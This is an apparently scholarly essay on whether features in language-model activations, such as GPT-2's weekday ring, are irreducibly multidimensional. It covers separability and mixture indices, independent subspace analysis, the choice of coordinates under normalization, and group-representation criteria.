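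Some of them could also be artefacts of small samples. A uniformly filled square has a true separability index of 0 bits. By my calculation, 1,000 points sampled from it would score about 0.4 bits on the 40-by-40 grid, and 200 points would score well over 1 bit, more than the real weekday plane's 0.95 bits. The estimate that Engels and colleagues describe doesn't correct for this, so a cluster could rank highly just because it is rarely active.

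### A ring or a cone?

The familiar picture of the GPT-2 weekday ring shows the second and third principal components because Engels and colleagues chose the plane in which the circle was clearest. The first component is usually an "intensity" direction that matches the radius of the circle. They suggest the whole structure is perhaps best thought of as a cone.

In an idealized cone, a day at angle θ with strength s sits at

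s × (h, cos θ, sin θ),

where h sets how far the cone extends along its axis. If the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance is h²/12 along the axis and 1/6 along each of the other two directions. Intensity is therefore the first component whenever h² is more than 2. At h² = 2, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.87, compared with 0.62 on a flat ring, and the most distant days have 0.37 instead of −0.90. The intensity component that the picture leaves out may therefore be a large part of what holds the cluster together in step 1.

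Varying intensity also changes the scores. Seen along its axis, a cone is a disc, and the strengths determine how the disc fills up. If a continuous ring varies in strength so that its points cover the disc evenly, the separability index is

log₂(π/e) = 0.21 bits,

whereas it is infinite for the ring alone. By the 0.5-bit standard that Engels and colleagues applied to their artificial clouds, a continuous circular feature could fail the test simply because it is sometimes weak and sometimes strong. Seven separate days would fare better, since they would form seven spokes with gaps between them.

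The cone isn't separable in three dimensions. No rotation of the axes makes the coordinates independent, because the ring gets wider as the intensity increases. Intensity and day could still be independent quantities, but the changes of axes that the definition permits can't separate a length from an angle. So it's unclear whether the weekday feature has two dimensions or three, and the search can't settle this because its scoring procedures work only in a plane.

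The ring's position among the components also varies. When Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts about calendar arithmetic, the circles appeared in the first two components at many layers. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, the prompts included a clock time as well as a day, and the weekday ring in Llama-3.1-8B was again in the second and third components. But the first component there mostly encoded the time, with 99% of its variance between hours. Always ignoring the first component would therefore discard different information in different experiments.

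### Reconstructions and raw activations

The tests are run on the points from step 2, which are the SAE's reconstruction of part of each activation vector. Engels and colleagues also projected raw Mistral activations from the weekday arithmetic prompts onto the plane they had found by clustering. The days again formed a circle, so the SAE's reconstruction did not create the weekday ring. Engels and colleagues did not report index scores for the raw points.

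Weekday activations are much more scattered in ordinary text. *Spokes, not a Ring* took 16-token excerpts from web pages, each ending in a day name, and projected the raw activations at that name onto the weekday plane. The points for a single day had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the ring's radius, not far below the distance of 0.90 times the radius between neighbouring days. The paper then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each one. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 times the radius, because most of it had come from the preceding text, which moved all seven days together.

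Rebuilding from a single cluster is meant to remove this sort of clutter, which is reasonable because the definition concerns only one feature's values. But the SAE also changes the shape of what remains. When only one direction in the cluster is active, the rebuilt vector lies exactly on that direction's ray, however widely the original points were scattered. Thin rays can have much more mutual information between their coordinates than the blurred clouds they replace, so a high score may partly reflect the sparsity that the SAE was trained to produce.

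A cluster can also leave out part of a feature. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) examined the Mistral SAE from the original search and selected 77 directions that respond to month names. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the set's total activation. If the clustering step finds a compact group like those 12, the tests will score only part of what the model represents about months.

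### What would random clusters score?

Engels and colleagues compared the circles with the other clusters in the same dictionary, but not with random or shuffled ones. A score of 0.95 bits is hard to interpret without knowing what a meaningless cluster would get.

A dispute over a different geometric claim shows why this matters. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* reported that Gemma and LLaMA-3 represent categorical concepts as polytopes, shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra. Four kinds of animal, for example, might form the corners of a tetrahedron. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with random concepts and found the same geometry. They trace the result to a step called whitening, which rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction. In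 a space with many dimensions, this makes almost any two vectors nearly perpendicular. Polytopes are also easy to find, since any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron.

This finding doesn't carry over directly to the circles. Seven random points in a high-dimensional space almost never lie on a ring in a single plane. The calendar order is even stronger evidence against chance. There are 360 ways to arrange seven days around a circle, ignoring rotations and reflections, so a random arrangement has a 1 in 360 chance of being in calendar order. For the twelve months, the chance is about 1 in 20 million. Searching several planes per cluster makes a chance match more likely, but not by enough to explain the months.

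The indices, however, don't depend on the order of the days, so shuffling the day labels would leave both scores unchanged. A regular ring also doesn't score better than a random scatter. Seven equally common points placed at random in a plane have the same exact separability index as an irregular heptagon, and that index is higher than a regular heptagon's. Seven unrelated features that happened to be active one at a time could therefore pass the separability test more easily than seven days arranged in a regular heptagon.

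Two controls would help. The first would run steps 2 to 4 on random sets of directions, matched to the real clusters in size and in how often the directions are active. The second would keep a real cluster's directions but shuffle each one's strengths separately across inputs, which preserves how often each is active but breaks any coordination between them. If the shuffled clusters scored as well as the originals, the scores would not be evidence of coordination.

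*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that SAE features cluster spatially far more than they would in a random geometry. This supports the idea that clusters reflect real structure, but it doesn't show whether any particular cluster is irreducible.

### Later searches

The published scores for language models come from GPT-2 small, released in 2019. A non-exhaustive literature search found no paper from 2025 or 2026 that reports either index, or a modified version, for a newer model. Later researchers have kept looking for multidimensional features but have judged them in other ways.

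Bhalla and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with a statistical model of which SAE features switch on and off together, accounting for how often each is active. In Llama 3.1 8B, they recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a previously unknown group for measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. They assess these groups mainly by their shape and by how well they match known concepts.

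Dalili and Mahdavi trained a dictionary whose entries are small subspaces instead of single directions. One six-dimensional entry in GPT-2 small responds to days, months, years and seasons, with each category in its own region. In the original search, days, months and years from the same layer of the same model were in three separate clusters. An irreducibility test should be able to settle this kind of disagreement, but this case would need a version that works in six dimensions.

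The results differ most on how common these features are. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual SAE features with quadratic functions of the activation vector, which can respond to a curved region as well as to a single direction. They describe multidimensional geometries as "highly prevalent" in language models, and their examples from Qwen 3.5 include years and US places. Engels and colleagues found five clear cases in about 2,500 inspected clusters. The two results may be compatible, because a group of points can spread over several dimensions and still be reducible.

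## Does the verdict change with the coordinates or the data?

The separability test allows an analyst to rotate, reflect and shift the axes, but not to stretch or bend them. A feature that no rotation can separate may still be separable under a wider range of maps, so a feature is irreducible only relative to the maps allowed. The verdict also depends on the inputs, because they determine the probabilities used in the test.

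### A slanted square and a disk

Take two independent variables a and b, each uniform between 0 and 1. Plotted against each other, they fill a square. Now suppose a network stores them as

(x, y) = (a, a + b).

The points fill a slanted parallelogram with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 1). If x and y were independent, every possible value of x could occur with every possible value of y, so a uniform cloud would fill a rectangle with sides along the axes. The parallelogram has corners of 45 and 135 degrees, and rotation doesn't change them, so no rotation makes it separable. An invertible linear map can make it separable, since replacing y with y − x recovers a and b.

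The separability index of the parallelogram is 0.36 bits, compared with 0 for the square. The best rotation puts one axis along b, but the coordinate on the perpendicular axis is then 2a + b, which still depends on b. A slant can raise the index more when a and b are fair coins with values 0 and 1. The map (a, 0.3a + b) sends the four corners of the square to points that no longer line up along two perpendicular axes at once, and the index rises from 0 to 1 bit.

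A uniformly filled unit disk is harder to split into independent coordinates. At x = 0, y can be anywhere from −1 to 1, but at x = 0.9 it must lie between −0.44 and 0.44. The mutual information between x and y is 0.21 bits, and rotation doesn't change it because the disk looks the same from every angle. Other linear maps don't remove the dependence either, because they turn the disk into an ellipse rather than the rectangle that independence would require. Polar coordinates are independent, because the share of points within radius r of the centre is r² in every direction, so the angle gives no information about the radius.

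Whether intensity and day count as one feature or two in GPT-2's weekday cone therefore depends on whether the definition permits polar coordinates.

The mixture index stays the same under any invertible linear map, because it already searches over every direction and measures the width of the band relative to the spread of the points. Engels and colleagues therefore combine two indices that respond differently when we slant a cloud of points, since the separability index can change and the mixture index can't.

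### Independent subspace analysis

Statisticians studied this problem long before anyone applied it to language models. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined independent component analysis (ICA) as the search for a linear transformation that minimizes the statistical dependence between components. A typical use is to recover several original signals from recordings that mix them. The model is

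x = As,

where s contains the independent sources, A is an unknown invertible matrix, and only x is observed. Comon presents ICA as an extension of principal component analysis. On the parallelogram, the principal components are uncorrelated but still share 0.42 bits. ICA recovers a and b.

It recovers them uniquely, apart from their order and scale, as long as at most one source is Gaussian. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a short proof for smooth densities, which is easiest to follow in two dimensions. The first step is to whiten the data so that they have variance 1 in every direction. This turns the parallelogram back into a square, possibly tilted, which leaves only a rotation to find.

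Now suppose that s₁ and s₂ are the true sources, and write g₁ and g₂ for the logarithms of their densities. Because the sources are independent, the log density of the pair is g₁(s₁) + g₂(s₂). If we rotate the axes by an angle θ, the new coordinates are independent only if the log density is again a sum of one function of each coordinate. Its mixed second derivative must then be zero everywhere:

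sin θ cos θ [g₁″(s₁) − g₂″(s₂)] = 0 for all s₁ and s₂.

One solution is that θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps or reverses the axes. The other is that g₁″ and g₂″ equal the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, and only Gaussians have quadratic log densities, so the exception is two Gaussian sources, which form a round cloud once whitened.

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that every source is a single number. Cardoso extended it to sources with several components each, but did not show that the resulting decomposition was unique. *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* (Theis, 2006) proved a uniqueness theorem, and its definition of irreducibility closely resembles the one Engels and colleagues later used. A random vector Y is an independent component of X if some invertible matrix A gives X = A(Y, Z), with Y and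 Z independent. A random vector is irreducible if it contains no independent component of lower dimension. Independent subspace analysis is the search for an invertible matrix that splits X into independent, irreducible parts.

Theis's theorem requires that X have a finite covariance and that none of its independent components be Gaussian. The decomposition then exists and is unique, except that we can reorder parts of equal dimension and apply any invertible linear map within a part. A second version allows Gaussian components by grouping them into a block. The data determine this block but not the axes inside it.

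Gutch and Theis (2007), in *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility*, identify irreducibility as the key condition here. Without it, three independent variables a, b and c could be grouped as {a, b} and {c}, or equally well as {a} and {b, c}. Comon's argument doesn't carry over to groups by itself. It relies on the fact that if two sums of independent variables are themselves independent, any variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) explains that this can fail for vectors, because a matrix can keep some components of a vector and discard others. Then only certain combinations of the components have to be Gaussian.

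If the theorem applied directly to a language model, the data alone would determine which subspaces are indivisible and how many dimensions each has. That would nearly settle the question of multidimensional features. There are three obstacles.

The first is superposition. The theorem needs an invertible matrix, so the parts can't have more dimensions in total than the space they occupy. It can apply to the plane of one candidate feature, but not to a whole layer that contains more features than neurons. (Whether a sparse dictionary is unique in that case is a separate problem.)

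Second, Theis's definition has no counterpart to the mixture condition. A one-hot encoding of three dog breeds forms a triangle, and no linear map can make its coordinates independent, so it is irreducible under Theis's definition. Engels and colleagues count it as reducible because it is a mixture.

The third obstacle is that estimates from a finite sample never show exact independence, even when the parts are independent. Theis's algorithm looks for axes that turn a set of estimated matrices into separate blocks, with one block per part. Theis notes that, because of errors, the exact method would always return a single block. The algorithm therefore treats entries below a threshold as zero, and Theis calls the choice of threshold "non-trivial". In one noisy simulation with 40 dimensions, a threshold of 0.1 recovered all ten block sizes, which ranged from 1 to 6. But the uniqueness theorem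 gives no way to choose the threshold when the true sizes are unknown.

Theis also applied ordinary ICA to three-dimensional data made up of one irreducible plane and one separate direction. Three standard algorithms, run 100 times each, never recovered the original axes, as expected, since no axes within the plane are special. Two of the three still separated the plane from the remaining direction. So a method designed to find only single directions can sometimes find the right subspace, though the axes it returns inside that subspace are arbitrary.

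### When every map is allowed

If polar coordinates can split a disk, we might want to permit all smooth maps and call a feature irreducible only if none of them can split it. Hardly anything would pass. Darmois had found the reason by 1952, with a construction that Hyvärinen and colleagues describe. Keep the first coordinate x, and replace the second with

z = P(Y < y | X = x),

which is the share of points with the same x that lie below the given point. For a continuous distribution, z is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the value of x, so x and z are independent.

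On the disk, the points with a given x form a vertical chord, and z measures how far up the chord a point lies. For example, the point (0.6, 0.4) is on a chord that runs from y = −0.8 to y = 0.8, so z = 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. The pair (x, z) identifies a point just as well as (x, y) does, and x and z are independent.

We could have started with y, the radius, or almost any other smooth function of the two coordinates. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that nonlinear ICA always has infinitely many solutions if the maps are unrestricted. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the consequence absurd, because any observed variable could count as an independent component if independence is the only criterion.

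Discrete data can be impossible to split into independent variables, but for reasons that have little to do with meaning. Two independent variables with m and n possible values produce m × n combinations. Seven is prime, so no relabelling of the seven days can split them into two such variables. Twelve equally common months do split, into the quarter of the year (four values) and the position within the quarter (three values). This difference hardly shows that the days form a more genuine unit than the months, and it disappears once noise spreads each day into a small continuous cloud, because Darmois's construction then applies to the days as well.

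The table shows which shapes split into independent parts under each class of maps. The months and the days each form the corners of a regular polygon, with all corners equally common and no noise.

| Shape | Rotations | Invertible linear maps | All invertible maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian cloud | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slanted parallelogram | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uniform disk | No | No | Yes |
| Twelve months | No | No | Yes |
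| Seven days | No | No | No |

Machine learning researchers had the same difficulty with disentanglement, which means learning representations in which each number tracks one underlying factor, such as the position or colour of an object in an image. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning such representations from unlabelled data is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. They showed that, for any set of independent factors with a density, infinitely many one-to-one maps mix every factor into every output but leave the overall distribution unchanged.

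We can build such a map for two independent uniform variables by converting each one to the standard Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotating the pair by 45 degrees, and converting back. The point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0), then (0.91, 0.91), and finally (0.82, 0.82). Each output depends on both inputs, but the outputs are still uniform and independent of each other, so someone who sees only the distribution can't tell which pair is the original.

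Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets, with 50 random starting points for each setting. The random start and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no way to pick out well-disentangled models without labels for the true factors. They accept that disentanglement may still be possible, since real data may have structure that a method can exploit, but they argue that researchers should state the assumptions they rely on. For an irreducibility test, the class of permitted maps is one of those assumptions.

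Some useful classes of maps lie between linear maps and all maps. Hyvärinen and Pajunen found that, in two dimensions, the solution is unique up to a rotation if the map is conformal, meaning that it preserves the angles at which curves cross, and some further conditions hold. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* proves that conformal maps are identifiable. It also studies a wider class, orthogonal coordinate transformations, in which the grid lines always cross at right angles, and shows that the properties of these maps rule out some spurious solutions.

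This wider class treats the two splits of the disk differently, because the circles and spokes of a polar grid cross at right angles everywhere, while the grid for x and z is skewed almost everywhere. A test that permitted orthogonal coordinate transformations could therefore separate intensity from day without accepting the arbitrary split along chords. This class seems to me a better match for the weekday cone than either rotations or unrestricted maps, although searching it would be much harder than trying 1,000 angles.

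### Is there a reason to prefer rotations?

Even among linear maps, we need a reason to allow rotations but not shears. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, argues that lengths and angles in activation space are partly a matter of convention. Suppose a layer produces the activation vector h and the next layer computes Wh. For any invertible matrix D, we can replace h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹. The product is still Wh, so the network computes the same function. Physicists call this kind of freedom to change the description a gauge freedom.

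In the parallelogram example, suppose the next layer computes 2a + 3b. If the network stores (a, b), the next layer's weights are 2 and 3. If it stores (a, a + b), the weights are −1 and 3, since −a + 3(a + b) is also 2a + 3b. The two networks give the same output on every input, but the separability index is 0 bits for the first and 0.36 bits for the second.

Cain measured how much the geometry can change in trained networks. In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, inserting such a map and its inverse left every prediction unchanged but altered the cosine similarity between pairs of activation vectors by 0.13 on average. Typically, one or two of each vector's ten nearest neighbours also changed. In an image classifier, stronger distortions changed the nearest neighbour of more than a third of the vectors.

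Cain's maps can change the angles between directions, so the problem extends beyond the separability index. The search for weekday clusters groups directions by cosine similarity, and the multidimensional superposition hypothesis requires features to be almost perpendicular.

But Cain's maps sit just before a final linear layer, and Cain acknowledges that normalization and other parts of a transformer may restrict the choice. In most current language models, each block of the network starts with root-mean-square normalization (RMSNorm), which divides the activation vector by a multiple of its length. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that this operation is compatible with every rotation Q:

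RMSNorm(xQ)Qᵀ = RMSNorm(x).

Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so we get the same result whether we rotate it before or after dividing by its length. Ashkboos and colleagues use this to rotate the whole residual stream, the vector that each block reads from and adds to, and adjust the weights so that the output stays the same. They then delete the least important directions to make the model smaller.

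A slant doesn't have this property. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1. The slant that maps (a, b) to (a, a + b) sends the first to (1, 1), which has length 1.41, and leaves the second unchanged. If we then divide each vector by its length and undo the slant, we get (0.71, 0) and (0, 1). The next layer's weights can't correct this, because the size of the error depends on the input.

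*SliceGPT* gives a principled case for allowing rotations of the residual stream, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) adds multiplying the whole stream by one common factor. In a transformer whose RMSNorm has no learned parameters, both changes produce an equivalent description of the model. The separability index is unaffected by exactly these changes, so two descriptions related by them always receive the same score.

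GPT-2 uses an older operation, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates from each one. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so an arbitrary rotation can change the model's output. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights.

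Most versions of RMSNorm also multiply each coordinate by a learned number, called a gain. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if we keep the gains as a separate step, and they differ enough between coordinates, the only rotations and reflections that preserve this form of the model are those that reorder the coordinates or flip their signs. If we absorb the gains into the weights, we can again use any rotation. In the paper's tests, random reorderings and sign flips changed the output scores of Llama-3.1-8B by less than 0.0001, while random sign flips changed those of GPT-2 by more than 100.

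The normalization gains also weaken the case for rotations. They stretch the activation vector before it enters the next layer, and each normalization has its own gains, so different layers receive differently stretched copies of the same plane. A researcher could reasonably run the test on the residual stream or on one of these copies, and the scores could differ.

I think a more serious problem is that RMSNorm divides by the length of the whole activation vector, and a single feature usually accounts for only a small part of that length. Suppose the vector has length 10, and the feature contributes (1, 0) in its own plane. Slanting that plane turns the contribution into (1, 1), which raises the total length from 10 to 10.05, an increase of half a percent. The network with the slanted plane would therefore behave almost exactly like the original. So RMSNorm barely constrains the shape of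 one small feature, even though it rules out slants of the entire space.

An obvious remedy is to whiten the plane before searching over rotations. Cain suggests whitening as one way to standardize the coordinates. Invertible linear maps would then leave the index unchanged, and in a plane the index would be zero exactly when some such map makes the two coordinates independent. Engels and colleagues don't whiten, and their rescaling leaves any slant in place. Whitening can create false structure when there are few points in many dimensions, as it did for the polytopes described earlier, but this is much less of a risk with thousands of points in a plane.

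Whitening wouldn't help with the disk, and it would make the coordinates depend on the texts, because it uses their covariance.

### The same network on different data

A researcher who changes the input texts changes the distribution that the tests score, even though the network stays exactly the same.

Latitude and longitude, the earlier example of a separable feature, illustrate this. A model might place every town in a plane according to its longitude and latitude. If we prompt it with towns spread evenly over a rectangular grid, the two coordinates are independent and the index is 0 bits. If we instead prompt it with Tokyo, Delhi, Shanghai, Mumbai, Beijing, Cairo, Mexico City and São Paulo, the first six are north of the equator and east of Greenwich, Mexico City is north and west, and São Paulo is south and west. Knowing only whether one of these cities is in the northern or southern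 hemisphere gives 0.29 bits about whether it is in the eastern or western one.

The choice of places can also change which parts the test finds. Mainland Italy runs diagonally from northwest to southeast, so the longitude and latitude of Italian towns are strongly correlated. Distance along the peninsula and distance across it would be closer to independent, so the test would select these rotated axes over longitude and latitude.

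The weekday ring is sensitive in the same way. If the texts mention only Monday to Friday, equally often, the idealized heptagon's score falls from 1.95 bits to 1.52. If Monday makes up 94% of the mentions and each other day 1%, identifying the day takes only 0.48 bits on average, and the index can't be higher than that. The ring would then look separable by the 0.5-bit standard, even though the positions of all seven days in the model's representation would be unchanged.

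The data can also make independent features look dependent. In a collection with many French cookbooks, French text and mentions of food would tend to occur together, even though the two are independent in most writing.

We could always run the test on the text the model was trained on. That gives a definite answer, and the training text is arguably the right distribution for explaining why training produced a particular representation. But training data contain accidental correlations. For example, the cities mentioned in any realistic text are unevenly spread over the globe, but that doesn't mean a model must treat longitude and latitude as a single variable.

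Work on nonlinear ICA suggests a better use of the variation between texts. Suppose half of our towns are spread evenly over a rectangle in Wyoming and the other half over a rectangle in Australia. Within each rectangle, longitude and latitude are independent. In the pooled data, each coordinate reveals which rectangle a town is in, so the two coordinates share 1 bit of information. Hyvärinen and colleagues review methods that require one set of components to be independent within every such segment, with distributions that change between segments. Each segment adds constraints. With enough variation and some technical assumptions, these constraints can make the solution essentially unique even for nonlinear maps, which a single pooled distribution can't do. The segments could be periods of time or the values of any other observed variable that changes the distributions suitably.

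An irreducibility test could do the same with news, fiction and computer code, checking whether one split works in all of them. If no split worked in any kind of text, the feature would be a stronger candidate for a single unit than one with a high score on a pooled sample. A split that worked in every kind would be evidence against treating the feature as a single unit, even if its parts were correlated in the pooled text. The published scores for GPT-2 can't be used to tell these cases apart, because each comes from a single pooled distribution.

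## Can the symmetry of a task show that a subspace is indivisible?

The statistical tests use only the positions of the points and how often each occurs. Another criterion uses the changes we can make to an input. For example, we can move a day of the week forward by one, which takes Monday to Tuesday and Sunday to Monday. We can also move forward by two to six days or stay put, which makes seven moves in all. Making any two moves in a row has the same effect as making one of the seven, and each has a move that undoes it. A set of moves with these properties is called a group, and this one is the cyclic group C₇.

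A representation of a group assigns an invertible matrix to each move, so that making two moves in a row corresponds to multiplying their matrices. (In interpretability, the word usually means any internal encoding.) On the idealized weekday ring, moving forward one day rotates the plane by 360/7 = 51.4 degrees:

(x, y) ↦ (0.62x − 0.78y, 0.78x + 0.62y).

This sends Monday, at (1, 0), to Tuesday, at (0.62, 0.78).

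A subspace is invariant if every matrix in the representation maps it into itself. A representation is irreducible if it has no invariant subspace except the origin and the whole space. Splitting the weekday plane would require an invariant line through the origin. But the rotation turns every line by 51.4 degrees, and only a turn of 0 or 180 degrees puts a line back on itself. The plane is therefore irreducible over the real numbers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) gives this argument for cyclic groups in general.

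This result avoids two weaknesses of the separability index. It doesn't depend on how often each day occurs, so texts that mostly mention Monday give the same answer. It also doesn't change under any invertible linear map, because such a map can move an invariant line but can't create or destroy one.

Unlike the two statistical indices, the criterion also depends on the order of the days. The seven days can be arranged around a regular heptagon in 360 ways, but a linear map can carry every day to the next in only three of them. In these three, each day is the same number of corners from the one before.

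### Real and complex numbers

The verdict changes if we allow complex numbers. An eigenvector is a nonzero vector that a matrix only multiplies by a number, so it spans an invariant line. The one-day rotation R has no real eigenvectors, but it has two complex ones:

R(1, −i) = (0.62 + 0.78i)(1, −i)

R(1, i) = (0.62 − 0.78i)(1, i).

The other moves are repetitions of R, so they have the same eigenvectors, and the complex plane splits into two one-dimensional parts.

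This doesn't give us two smaller features. Any real point (x, y) equals

½(x + iy)(1, −i) + ½(x − iy)(1, i).

For Tuesday, the two coefficients are 0.31 + 0.39i and 0.31 − 0.39i. They are always complex conjugates, so the first determines the second, and each contains both real coordinates. Since activations are real numbers, a network can't change one coefficient without changing the other, so the relevant question here is whether the subspace can be divided over the real numbers.

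A plane can be irreducible without being the unit in which a network stores the days. Suppose a network gives each day its own axis in seven dimensions. Moving forward one day shifts the value on each axis to the next axis, which is a linear operation. The real irreducible representations listed in Chughtai and colleagues' appendix imply that this seven-dimensional space splits into one line and three planes, all irreducible. None of these four parts corresponds to a single day. In one of the planes, the projections of the seven axes form exactly the idealized weekday ring, even though the network has seven separate day features.

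### One square, two groups

Take a square with corners at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). We can choose various groups of moves that take corners to corners:

| Moves (each group also includes staying put) | Lines that every move preserves | Does the plane split? |
|---|---|---|
| A half turn | Every line through the origin | Yes, in infinitely many ways |
| Flipping either axis or both | The two axes | Yes, in one way |
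| Quarter, half and three-quarter turns | None | No |

The flips and the quarter turns form groups of the same size, and each group can take any corner of the square to any other. If the corners represent the outcomes of two coin tosses, the natural moves are turning over either coin, and the plane splits into one axis per coin. If the corners represent the four seasons in order, the natural move is a quarter turn to the next season, and the plane is indivisible. The separability test classifies the square as reducible in both cases because it does not take the moves into account.

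Adding transformations to a group can remove invariant subspaces but not create them, because an invariant subspace must be preserved by every transformation in the group. An analyst who assumes more symmetry may therefore find larger indivisible subspaces.

### Direct sums and tensor products

When the flips split the square's plane into two axes, the plane is the direct sum of two one-dimensional representations. In a direct sum, each group element's matrix has one block per part, and the dimensions of the parts add. By Maschke's theorem, every representation of a finite group over the real or complex numbers is a direct sum of irreducible ones, so finding a smaller nonzero invariant subspace is enough to show that the whole space splits.

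An appendix by Engels and colleagues sketches an alternative definition of reducibility based on interventions and connects it with the group-theoretic notion, "specifically, reducibility into a tensor product representation". This needs correcting, because a tensor product is a different construction from a direct sum. It multiplies every coordinate of one representation by every coordinate of the other, so combining representations with two and three coordinates gives six coordinates, rather than the five in a direct sum.

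A tensor product can also be irreducible. Let x and y be the values of the two coins, each +1 or −1. The product xy is +1 when the coins match, and turning over either coin reverses its sign. This gives the tensor product of the x and y representations, which has only one dimension and so can't be split. The mistake doesn't affect the scores Engels and colleagues report, because those use the statistical definition.

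### Disentanglement by symmetry

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, used groups to define disentanglement so that a factor can occupy several dimensions. Their example is an object on a grid that can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour around a circle of hues. An object that leaves one side reappears on the opposite side. The full group is a product of three smaller groups, one for each kind of change.

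Their definition has three conditions. The group must act on the encodings as well as on the world. Changing the world and then encoding it must give the same result as encoding it and then applying the corresponding change. Finally, the encoding space must divide into subspaces that each respond to only one of the smaller groups. In the linear version, each change to the encodings must also be multiplication by a matrix.

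For a grid with N positions each way and N hues, Higgins and colleagues give a linear solution:

f(x, y, c) = (e^(2πix/N), e^(2πiy/N), e^(2πic/N)).

These are three complex numbers or six real ones, so each factor has a ring in its own real plane. One real dimension isn't enough under the linearity condition, because the matrix for "next hue" would be a single real number whose Nth power is 1, and only 1 and −1 can satisfy that. Higgins and colleagues also trained a network that encoded each factor approximately along a single straight axis. This roughly fits the general definition, but the moves are no longer linear and the encoding loses the wraparound. The number of dimensions a factor needs therefore depends on whether the definition requires linearity.

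Some groups have no suitable factorization. For example, rotations of an object in three dimensions about different axes affect each other, because the result depends on the order of the turns. Higgins and colleagues conclude that the encoding should have a single subspace for rotations about all three axes.

Other groups have several factorizations, and the definition always refers to a particular one. On the grid, an encoding that mixes horizontal and vertical position is disentangled if we treat position as one factor, but entangled if we treat it as two. Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a "natural" factorization and leave finding it to future work.

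The months show how much this assumption matters. Moving forward one month is the same as moving forward four and back three, so the twelve monthly moves factor into a group of four-month steps and a group of three-month steps. On a ring of months, these steps rotate the same plane by 120 and 90 degrees, so the ring is entangled relative to this factorization even though its plane is irreducible. A disentangled encoding would need two planes, one for the month number's remainder after division by three and one for its remainder after division by four, which few people would call a natural property of a month.

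Higgins and colleagues also say, incorrectly, that a cyclic group with four moves may factor into two smaller groups. A four-move group that factors this way must be the group of two independent flips, in which making any move twice returns us to the start, whereas a quarter turn in the cyclic group has to be made four times.

Later work tried to make the definition usable. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that a learner must act on its environment to find such encodings. The square makes this plausible, because its four points fit both groups and we can tell which is right only by seeing the moves. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) works on measuring how well an encoding meets the linear definition, but the measurement still depends on a stated factorization.

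*Latent Space Symmetry Discovery* (2023) instead learns the symmetry from data, but it describes a failure called "fallacious symmetry", in which the encodings collapse into a low-dimensional subspace where the learned transformations may do nothing. *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (2023) extends the approach from groups to more general sets of actions. The extension matters for text because some edits, such as deleting a word, have no unique inverse and so can't belong to a group.

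Knowing the symmetry group may not be enough to identify every subspace. Suppose a network stores today and tomorrow on two separate weekday rings. Moving forward one day turns both rings by the same angle, so there are infinitely many ways to split their four-dimensional space into two invariant planes. *Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees* (2025) relates Higgins and colleagues' subspaces to isotypic subspaces, which gather all copies of the same irreducible representation. Here, the isotypic subspace is the whole four-dimensional space, and we can't identify today's plane from the symmetry alone.

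### Networks trained on group operations

Small networks trained on group operations provide the best evidence that training can produce these units. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to combine two moves from a group. In their main example, the group was S₅, the 120 ways to reorder five objects, and the training data was 40% of all pairs. One representation of S₅ is the sign, which is +1 if a reordering takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Another, the standard representation, uses 4-by-4 matrices.

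The network's input embeddings, which assign a vector to each reordering, used only 17 of the 120 available dimensions. One matched the sign, and the other 16 matched the entries of the standard matrices. Chughtai and colleagues then removed the part of the hidden layer that encoded the combined reordering's standard matrix. The loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. They concluded that the network multiplies the two matrices and uses the result to identify the answer.

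Later researchers revised this account of the algorithm. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task and architecture and concluded that neurons track simpler facts, such as whether a reordering sends object 1 to position 5. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that explains both observations. In the standard representation, for example, the matrices permute five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the neurons use projections of these vectors.

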